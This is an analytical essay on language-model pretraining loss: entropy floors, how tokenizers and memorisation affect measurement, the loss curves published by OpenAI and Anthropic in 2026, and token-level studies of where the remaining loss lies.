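| Educational web pages, up to 512 bytes | 0.442 | 0.411 | 0.411 to 0.442 |

All figures are in nats per byte. The study didn't run its two best models on C4, which may explain a little of the difference, but GLM-4.5-Base scored 0.353 on the recent pages and 0.417 on C4. Two samples of ordinary English web pages can therefore have quite different losses. The educational pages also came with much less context, which should raise their floor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base did worse than Kimi-K2-Base under the 512-byte settings, 0.473 against 0.442, although it did better on the recent pages. Each test has its own floor, and a model's distance from that floor applies only to that test.

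The floor per token also depends on the tokenizer. At 4.7 bytes per token, a floor of 0.317 nats per byte is 1.49 nats per token, and at 4 bytes per token it is 1.27. The same conversion puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base at about 1.57 nats per token, which is below both versions of the Chinchilla constant. The constant is for a different mixture of text and a different tokenizer, so this doesn't show that the model's loss is lower than the floor Chinchilla estimated.

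The amount of computation matters too. Finzi and colleagues point out that text with little entropy can look like noise to an observer with limited computation. Suppose a web page prints a short document followed by its SHA-256 fingerprint, a string of 64 characters that a standard program calculates from the document. The document determines the fingerprint completely, so the fingerprint adds nothing to the entropy. But a language model that must predict the fingerprint without running the program can almost certainly do no better than guess among 16 possibilities for each character. This adds 64 × ln 16, or 177 nats, to the loss. On a page of 10,000 bytes, that is 0.018 nats per byte, more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's whole estimated gap.

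Few pages contain fingerprints, but many contain other text that can be worked out, such as totals, dates and the results of calculations. If ordinary language models can't work out some of this text, a curve fitted to their losses will count the resulting loss as part of the floor, even though a predictor with more computation could get the text right. The fitted floor may therefore be too high for a model that can reason or run programs before it predicts.

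### Memorised text and rare failures

If a model has memorised some of the test text, its measured loss is no longer an upper bound on the floor, and even a little memorisation matters here. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had memorised 2% of the test text and predicted it perfectly, its loss on the other 98% would have to be 0.3405 nats per byte for the average to be 0.3337. Memorisation would then have lowered the measured loss by 0.0068 nats per byte, about 40% of the estimated gap, and the supposed upper bound would be too low by the same amount.

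Recent pages reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a page with a recent date may still contain older quotations or standard wording that appears on many sites. Their comparison with C4 can't isolate the effect of memorisation, because the two collections differ in other ways. If memorisation were the main difference, the models should have done better on the older pages, but they did worse.

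New text can also make a model look further from the floor than it is for practical purposes. A page from August 2026 may report an election result or a football score that was missing from the training data of any earlier model. A perfect model of the source would give that result a high probability because other pages from that month point to it. An older model's extra loss on the result therefore counts as reducible, but training a larger network on the same old data couldn't remove it.

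Held-out loss also has a more basic limit as an estimate of the true loss, the average over everything the source could produce. Surprisal has no maximum, so a very rare token can add a lot to the true loss without appearing in the test. Suppose a token that occurs once in a million has a surprisal of 10,000 nats. It adds 0.01 nats per token to the true loss, but a test of 90,000 tokens has a 91% chance of not containing it. A larger test has the same problem with rarer tokens. For any finite test size, some combination of source and model has an arbitrarily high true loss but almost always gets a low test loss. No method that uses only the test results can be reliable for every source and model.

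Developers can prevent the extreme cases by changing the model's probabilities slightly. If they take 99.9% of the model's prediction and spread the other 0.1% evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, every token gets a probability of at least 1 in 100 million. No surprisal can then exceed 18.4 nats, and the change raises the loss by at most 0.001 nats per token. With this limit, the average over a random sample does approach the true loss as the sample grows. But the sample has to be large and come from the kind of text being studied. Ninety-six web passages can show roughly how well a model predicts ordinary prose, but they contain almost nothing about rare subjects, where a model could still have a lot to learn.

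## Whether frontier pretraining loss is levelling off

In late 2024, several news organisations reported that new base models were improving less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion with the team that trained it, OpenAI's convention was a hundredfold increase for each whole version number, so half a number should mean about a tenfold increase. But many users found GPT-4.5 only slightly better than GPT-4o, and the most visible progress that year came from reasoning models trained with RL.

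Some people thought pretraining had only paused. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* cited evidence from open models that RL works better on a base model with more pretraining, which gave developers a reason to return to pretraining. Raschka argued throughout 2025 that pretraining had become boring next to RL but was not plateauing. Outsiders had no good way to settle the question because leading laboratories rarely published their losses. OpenAI published its losses on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic on 4 December, both as a contribution to shared limits on the development of more powerful models.

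### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The table shows some of them, including values that 机器之心 reports from the charts.

| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
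| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. The GPT-4.5 team already considered this its best held-out test, because the code isn't public and a model can't have memorised it from the web. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. Results on one company's code are also only indirect evidence of how well a model predicts other text, such as novels or medical papers.

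Pachocki links loss levels to abilities. In 杨's account, models with losses below 0.8 transformed cybersecurity and advanced mathematics. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Cotra and Denain, who work at the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. If the later rate continued from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 about six weeks later. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would take almost three years. The later rate can't last long, because the loss would reach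 zero in under five years.

The decline covered by the earlier line was uneven, with most of the fall before 2026 coming between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From GPT-4 to o3, released two years later, the loss fell by only 0.008. Mowshowitz notes that the loss was still at a similar level with GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, and started falling again with GPT-5.3.

The people who reported a stall were right about the loss of OpenAI's released models, with GPT-4.5 as a partial exception. But OpenAI might have been able to lower it. GPT-4o was much cheaper to use than GPT-4, so the company may have used better methods to reach the same loss at a lower cost. Models with nearly identical losses may also share a base model, in which case they count as one attempt at pretraining.

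### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's losses, again as 机器之心 reports them from the charts, start with Claude 1.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
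| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September or November 2026 (accounts differ) | 0.237 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's lowest loss (0.225) is less than a third of OpenAI's (0.732), but these figures don't show whose models predict better. Each laboratory measures loss on its own code, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and in different units, according to Faisal. The units alone could account for the difference. If OpenAI's figure were per token and Anthropic's per byte, for example, the two losses would be equal at an average of 3.25 bytes per token.

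oaoage says that only the slopes are comparable. Even a slope depends on its units, though, so percentage changes and the timing of bends are safer. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's loss fell by 11%. Over roughly the same two years, OpenAI's fell by 1% from GPT-4 to o3, or 4% from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Claude 1 may have been an easier starting point to improve on. Still, Anthropic's curve has no flat stretch as long as OpenAI's.

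The much steeper fall that 机器之心 describes in Anthropic's loss in 2026 is less clear than the bend in OpenAI's curve. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 it fell by 0.013, which is 0.031 a year using 机器之心's September date for Fable 5.2, or 0.022 a year using Epoch AI's release date of 9 November. The decline across released models therefore sped up by about half at most. Loss fell faster across the internal models, by 0.013 in three months, but there are only three of them. Putting internal and released models on one line also exaggerates the change, because the internal model of August already had about the same loss as the later Fable 5.2. There could have been a sudden drop between February 2025 and April 2026, since 机器之心 lists no values for that period.

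### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and in many cases far fewer. That limit is less than 170 times what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations. Laboratories still need computation for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

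If algorithms were also the main cause at OpenAI, the fast decline might continue. Pachocki reports that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and he thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. But Kaplan's disclosure is about Anthropic, and OpenAI's much sharper drop could also have involved a large increase in computation.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI released a backlog of improvements all at once. On this account, OpenAI spent about two years failing to scale up pretraining while its researchers kept finding better methods. It then fixed the problem with a model known internally as Spud, in about March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. By then OpenAI also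 had far more computing capacity than its recent pretraining runs had used, so it could scale up again quickly. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra fit this story, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four.

gw doesn't claim to have proved this but treats it as the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. Anthropic's curve gives it some support. A general acceleration in algorithms should have affected both companies, but Anthropic's released models sped up far less in 2026 than OpenAI's did, and only OpenAI had a long flat stretch to make up for. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up the backlog. The unreleased model's loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, so this had not obviously happened by November.

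An uncorrected change of tokenizer might also explain part of the flat stretch in the curve. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but the newer o200k for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If it produced 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 per old token, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91.

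A tokenizer change doesn't explain the drop in 2026. To lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 without better prediction, the new tokenizer would have to split the same code into 18% more tokens. That would make the models slower and more expensive to run, so OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen it.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, given the small amount of held-out data. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the shape, because every model predicts the same text. If the difference between two models' surprisals has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across tokens, about 50 independent tokens are enough to detect an average difference of 0.14 nats. Tokens in real code are far from independent, so the test would need many more, but even a small codebase has hundreds of thousands. A small test set is a bigger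 problem for the flat stretch, where the differences are only a few thousandths of a nat.

A systematic error is harder to rule out. If some of the test code had leaked into the training data, a newer model might have memorised it. But to lower the average from 0.90 to 0.76, the model would have to predict more than 15% of the test text perfectly from memory, which is a lot for a test that OpenAI chose for its secrecy. Changes in the training procedure are a more plausible source of error. Developers usually make smaller parameter adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the measured loss. According to Kaplan, changes to this schedule, extra training objectives and a mismatch in the format of the test data can all make a loss look worse with little effect on the finished model. OpenAI could have changed any of these for ordinary engineering reasons and unintentionally bent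 the curve.

METR found that the ECI did not speed up nearly as much as the loss did, which gives Ord's suspicion some support. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one of the other possible reasons for this difference. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so two models with the same benchmark scores can have quite different losses. They present this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports.

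### Better data

Changes in the training data might explain part of the fall in loss. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from decisions such as how much code to put in the training mix. OpenAI's test consists of code, so a model trained on more code would probably score better even if it predicted other text no better.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the contribution of data from that of model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe (the architecture and training method) and a public collection of training text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and much more carefully filtered. They then trained small models by combining recipes and collections from different years,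 using up to 10^19 operations.

Patel and Han couldn't compare these models by their loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data, and a model's loss depends partly on how closely its training data resemble the test text. Instead, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, and repeated runs to reduce the noise. The same objection applies to OpenAI's curve, which compares models trained on different data by their loss on one company's code.

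Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since the sum of their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year, well below the factor of three a year in the estimates Ord cites.

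One reason may be the experiment's small scale. A run of 10^26 operations is ten million times larger than its largest run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might save about 10% of the computation in a run of 10^20 operations but cut it by a factor of four at 10^25. Patel and Han similarly note that much of the research on model design has made very large runs possible, by preventing numerical failures or reducing memory use, and that their experiment with small models doesn't measure this benefit.

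They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models. A small model can't store much, so it benefits when developers leave out poor text. A large model can store far more, and filtering too strictly would mean training it on the same text dozens of times, which makes it worse. The ratio of about three to one between data and recipes may therefore not hold at the frontier. But the experiment makes it plausible that data account for a large part of the fall in pretraining loss.

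If they do, a shortage of good text might make the loss level off before it nears the entropy floor. Developers can filter a fixed collection only so much, and Patel and Han did not test how far synthetic data can replace new human writing. They have no particular reason to expect such a stall. AI systems could also speed up research on choosing data, because they can train small models on different mixtures and compare the results.

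### How far away the floor might be

Leaving aside leaks and sampling error, the floor is no higher than 0.732 for OpenAI's code and 0.225 for Anthropic's. Taking OpenAI's plateau at about 0.90 as the floor would have overestimated it by at least 0.17 nats per token.

A more careful estimate would probably have gone wrong too. Suppose OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with ten times as much computation as GPT-4. On the Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase halves the reducible loss, so a tenfold one removes about 29% of it. The loss fell by 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If that was 29% of GPT-4's reducible loss, the total reducible loss was about 0.12 and the floor about 0.79. GPT-6.2 Astra has since gone below that. (The change of tokenizer could have distorted this estimate, which would be one more reason not to trust it.)

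The loss could have fallen steeply in 2026 even if the floor is close, because a developer can approach a floor quickly by making a large enough effort. The same formula gives a rough estimate of that effort as an increase in effective computation, which counts better algorithms and data as equivalent to more computation. Assuming OpenAI's loss fell from 0.90 in late 2025 to 0.732 in November 2026, the size of the increase depends on where the floor is.

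| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, late 2025 | Reducible loss, November 2026 | Increase in effective computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 9-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 37-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 230-fold |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1,600-fold |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 190,000-fold |

At the growth rates Ord cites, effective computation rises about 12-fold a year. One year of such growth would imply a floor of about 0.36, leaving half of the unreleased model's loss reducible. But if gw is right that OpenAI applied about three years of progress in one, the increase would be about 1,700-fold and the implied floor about 0.65, leaving only a ninth of the loss reducible. A floor of 0.70 would require a far larger increase than either, which is weak evidence against a floor that high.

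These estimates could be far off. The Chinchilla formula comes from a different mixture of text and older training methods, and the loss on code may fall faster with computation than the formula implies. If part of the drop came from a larger share of code in the training data, the calculation also wrongly counts that part as general progress. The exercise still shows that the same loss curve can fit a distant floor or a fairly close one, depending on why the loss fell.

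A new plateau would be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI might have used up its backlog, good training data might be running short, or developers might be delaying training. Anthropic has announced that it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safety. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation. That would help, because a delay flattens the curve when loss is plotted against time, but not when it is plotted against computation.

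## Which tokens hold the remaining loss

OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves average over every token in a test set, so they don't show which tokens still have a high loss, or why. A token can be hard to predict because the writer could reasonably have chosen other words, the model never learned a fact, or the answer takes more computation than the model can do in one forward pass.

A minority of tokens account for most of the total loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, recorded the loss of the Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens from The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. But those tokens added little to the average loss, most of which came from tokens with a loss of about 5 to 10 bits, where the model had given the actual token a probability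 between 1/32 and 1/1,024.

A token can have a high loss that a better model couldn't reduce much. Suppose one web page lists winning lottery numbers and another lists sums with their answers. A model that can't do arithmetic gives each possible last digit a probability of 1/10 on both pages, for a loss of 2.3 nats. If all digits are equally common, the model is also calibrated, because each digit appears 10% of the time, as it predicts. Better arithmetic could remove all of this loss on the answers but none of it on the lottery numbers.

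For a calibrated model, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues write this division as

average entropy of the model's predictions = H(Y|X) + I(Y;X|Q)

Here X is the context, Y the next token and Q the model's prediction. The left side equals the loss. H(Y|X) is the entropy of the text, and I(Y;X|Q) is the reducible loss, expressed as the information about the next token that the context contains and the prediction lacks. All 2.3 nats are in H(Y|X) for the lottery digits and in I(Y;X|Q) for the sums. Researchers can't determine this split from a single prediction, so they compare predictions made at different stages of training, by models of different sizes or with different amounts of context.

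### Tokens that training improves

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) trained TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion training tokens, they measured its loss on each of about 320,000 held-out tokens.

| Loss on the token during training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| Fell from high to low | 26% |
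| High throughout | 11% |
| Rose from low to high | 12% |

Loss clearly improved on only about a quarter of the tokens. Lin and colleagues think the tokens that stayed hard to predict were probably mostly random. Some may have been, but a small model would also fail throughout training to predict the digits of a long multiplication, which aren't random.

They then tried training only on tokens that looked useful. They first trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text, and scored each token in the larger collection by its excess loss:

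excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

A token's excess loss is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of a reference model. If both models have a loss of 6 nats on a lottery digit, the excess loss is zero and training skips the digit. Training also skips a comma that both models predict easily. It keeps a token on which the model in training has a loss of 6 nats and the reference model only 1, because the excess loss is 5. Lin and colleagues kept the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy on nine tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 21.6% with ordinary training to 38.1% for TinyLlama, and from 55.8% to 66.2% for Mistral. Lower loss went with higher accuracy only for the selected tokens.

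Much of this gain came from the reference model's high-quality training data, part of which GPT models had written. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on ordinary mathematical web pages instead, selection raised TinyLlama's average on six of the tests by 3.3 points at most. With the high-quality data, the gain on those tests was about 22 points. So excess loss picks out tokens that resemble good mathematical writing as well as tokens that are learnable. It also misses anything the reference model hasn't learned to predict, so an obscure theorem that neither model can predict gets the same score as a lottery number.

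### Many abrupt gains behind a smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues suggest that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many sudden improvements. In their quantization model, a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, such as a fact or a method like addition. The network either has a quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently used ones first.

Suppose, for example, that every token depends on exactly one quantum, and that the share of tokens that depend on the kth most common quantum is proportional to 1/k². The loss on a token is 5 nats before the model learns its quantum and 1 nat afterwards, so the floor is 1 nat.

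| Quanta learned | Tokens whose quantum is still missing | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.57 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.024 | 1.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.002 | 1.002 |

Going from 100 quanta to 1,000 lowers the total loss by only 2%. But on each token that needs one of the 900 new quanta, the probability of the correct answer jumps from 0.7% to 37%. The average looks smooth because each jump affects few tokens.

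If the shares are instead proportional to 1/k^(α+1), the reducible loss after n quanta is roughly proportional to n^(−α). A network with N parameters can hold a number of quanta proportional to N, so its reducible loss falls as N^(−α), like the parameter term in the Chinchilla formula. If the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the number of quanta it can learn from D tokens grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

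With Chinchilla's parameter exponent of 0.34, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues published 0.28, which is close, but the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the model usually predicts too small an exponent for training time.

The mechanism works as described on an artificial task. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 kinds of puzzle, some much more common than others. In each kind, the network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The networks learned each kind suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a power law.

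In real text, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one size of Pythia model, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues explain this by supposing that most tokens depend on many quanta, though they acknowledge that a continuous process might be a simpler explanation. The sudden drops could also be noise, because each model size had only one training run. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) considers whether the smooth loss curve comes from the training procedure, from a power law in each token's loss, or from different tokens being learned at different times, and its title suggests the last.

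If something like the quantization model is right, much of the reducible loss is on tokens that need rarely used quanta, and a small fall in loss can mean that a language model has learned many new ones. This supports Gwern's view that the last reductions are valuable, but a singer's birthplace and a method of proof count equally in the quantization model. Michaud and colleagues tried to identify quanta by grouping tokens for which training would change the network in similar ways. In one group, the tokens continued a numbered sequence. But they used the smallest Pythia model and only tokens it already predicted well, so the groups don't show what a large model still lacks.

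### The rank of the correct token

Yan and colleagues divide the loss according to how the model gets tokens wrong. For each token in a test, they count how many other tokens the model considered more likely than the correct one. An error of 0 means the correct token came first, and an error of 4 means it came fifth. Write p(e) for the share of tokens with error e, and S(e) for the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token in those cases. Let C be the sum of all the S(e), and let q(e) = S(e)/C. Then

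loss = −Σ p(e) log p(e) + Σ p(e) log [p(e)/q(e)] − log C

loss = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence

Error-entropy is low when the correct token nearly always has the same rank, which after training is first place. Self-alignment is low when the model's probabilities match how often it makes each size of error. Confidence is high when the model gives little probability to tokens ranked below the correct one.

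Suppose a model ranks the correct token first 70% of the time, second 20% and third 10%, and typically gives it probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05 at those ranks. Then C, the sum of those probabilities, is 1.05. The loss is the error-entropy (0.802 nats) plus the self-alignment (0.025) minus the confidence (0.049), which comes to 0.778 nats. Nearly all of the loss comes from error-entropy.

Yan and colleagues measured all three quantities on Wikipedia, web pages and code, using 32 models, the largest about 100,000 times the size of the smallest. The table shows how well a power law in model size fitted each quantity across all the models, with 1 being a perfect fit.

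| Quantity | Wikipedia | Web pages (C4) | Code (GitHub) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Error-entropy | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Self-alignment | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Confidence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that only error-entropy really follows a scaling law. A plausible reason is that bigger models are better at finding the right token, but even a small model can learn how often it is wrong. After enough training, the models' probabilities matched their error rates almost exactly, so extra size could do little to improve the match. Error-entropy makes up close to 90% of the loss in small models and less in large ones. Yan and colleagues think this is why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the usual law predicts.

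The separation is less clear within single model families. Among the Qwen models, self-alignment fits a power law on Wikipedia and code almost as well as error-entropy does. On web pages, the total loss fits slightly better than error-entropy for both Pythia and GPT-2.

Error-entropy also includes randomness in the text itself, which scaling can't reduce. In the earlier "I really like" example, even a perfect predictor that ranks "it" first is wrong half the time and has an error-entropy of 1 bit.

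*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, suggests that as models grow, they improve faster at placing the correct token among their top guesses than at ranking it first. The paper measured how often the correct token was among a model's top k guesses. In 24 models, the negative logarithm of that share fell as a power of model size, with an exponent close to 0.2 for the top 100 guesses but less than 0.1 for the top guess alone. A tenfold larger model would therefore cut this quantity by about 37% for the top 100 and by at most 21% for the top guess. The slower improvement for the top guess could be because the choice among the last few candidates is partly chance, or because that choice takes the most understanding.

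### Gains that cancel out

Average loss can stay nearly flat while the loss on individual tokens changes a lot. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and also examined two larger OLMo models. In every model, the loss fell quickly for the first few thousand training steps, then began falling much more slowly, an abrupt change they call loss deceleration. In the smallest model this happened at a loss of 4.05 nats, and each later doubling of the number of steps cut the loss by about 0.9%. OLMo-7B reached 2.64 nats before the slowdown, and each later doubling cut its loss by about 3.6%.

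To find out why, they measured how far improvements on some tokens were offset by deterioration on others:

interference = 1 − |sum of the changes in loss| / sum of the sizes of the changes

If the loss falls by 3 nats on one token and rises by 1 on another, the interference is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. If it falls by 21 and rises by 19, the net fall is still 2 nats, but the interference is 0.95. During deceleration, interference rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself makes progress ten times slower. The average size of the changes also shrank, but this made progress only 1.5 times slower. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning. They trace it to the parameter changes that would lower the loss on different tokens, which increasingly point in opposite directions. Zero-sum learning may also be one reason the loss rose on 12% of tokens in the *Rho-1* experiment.

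Interference can come from a model's limits or from the randomness of the text. A model at the floor already gives "it", "you" and "chocolate" their true probabilities, so any small adjustment that helps on sentences ending in "it" hurts just as much on the others, and interference is almost complete. The small models in this study can't have been at the floor, because bigger ones reached a much lower loss. Their improvement slowed on tokens that a larger network could still predict better. Nobody has published the same measurement for a frontier model, where it would be harder to tell the two causes apart.

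### Tokens that depend on distant text

Average loss can be almost useless for measuring a particular ability. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that, across several models, perplexity on a set of government reports had no correlation with scores on LongBench, a set of tasks that require using information from a long document.

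To find the tokens that matter, Fang and colleagues had a model predict each token twice, once with the whole preceding document and once with only a short stretch just before it. Fewer than 10% of the tokens in the reports gained more than 2 nats from the full document, which means they became at least 7.4 times as probable. The researchers kept only these tokens, then dropped any that stayed improbable even with the full document. They call the perplexity on the remaining tokens LongPPL. Its correlation with LongBench scores was −0.96, so models that predicted these tokens better tended to score higher.

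Distant text does help with many other tokens, but usually only a little. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens in almost all of its tests. LongPPL suits the long-context ability it was designed to measure, but ordinary perplexity was the better guide in a test on short chains of reasoning, with a correlation of 0.82 against about 0.6 for LongPPL (*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, 2026).

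So loss on a small set of tokens can track an ability that the average loss doesn't reflect. For LongPPL, that ability is mostly finding and using information from earlier in the document. LongPPL drops tokens that stay hard to predict even with the full document, so it also leaves out any that need difficult reasoning about the document.

### Tokens that steer a chain of reasoning

The best-known evidence that a minority of tokens matters for reasoning comes from RL. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B write solutions to competition mathematics problems and calculated the entropy of its predictions at more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the tokens, meaning the model was almost certain what to write next, and above 0.672 nats at only 20%. Words with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and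 "because", which often begin a new step or change the direction of the reasoning. Word endings and parts of formulas had very low entropy.

Wang and colleagues then used RL to train two versions of each of three base models. One version learned from every token, and the other only from the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. The table shows their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

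| Base model | RL on all tokens | RL on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

The largest gain from training on only the uncertain 20% of tokens was on AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, where the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training on the other 80% gave much worse results. Wang and colleagues think concentrating on uncertain tokens keeps a model trying different approaches for longer. The models trained on uncertain tokens also wrote longer answers, which may account for some of the improvement.

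High entropy is only a rough guide to which tokens matter. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared base models with their RL-trained versions, token by token. One RL method left the probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions, and another at more than 98%. But the first method changed some predictions that the base model had been confident about, which a rule based on entropy would miss. The word itself is also only a rough guide, because "the" was among the most common words at heavily changed positions even though most uses of it hardly changed.

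These results measure the entropy of the model's own output, so they don't show where the loss on human text lies. A better reasoner also isn't necessarily less uncertain at these tokens. In the run that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, more than 86% of the most uncertain positions were the same before and after RL, and the entropy there tended to rise even though the model became better at mathematics. Much of that uncertainty therefore can't have been a mistake that training needed to remove.

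### Reasoning, facts or chance

*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it measures the loss of models trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Among the 10% of tokens with the highest loss, the most common were words that mark a logical transition or a change of approach. Simple calculations such as "3 + 2 = 5" had a low loss. The DeepSeek-R1 solutions had a lower average loss because they contained more of these calculations.

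However, a high loss on "therefore" may only mean that the writer could equally well have put "so", and the same proof can follow either word. Some of these tokens decide between a good approach and a bad one, but the loss alone doesn't distinguish them from free choices of wording. The solutions also came from models, and ordinary web text contains far less step-by-step reasoning.

For ordinary text, there is at least as much evidence that the hard tokens depend on facts and chance as that they depend on reasoning. Oh and Linzen found that larger models outperform people especially at predicting proper names, so part of the past fall in loss came from memorization. I think the token-level studies give strong evidence that average loss poorly describes what a model still has to learn, but only weak evidence that most of what remains is reasoning. None of them divides the remaining loss of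 a 2026 frontier model into reasoning, facts and chance.

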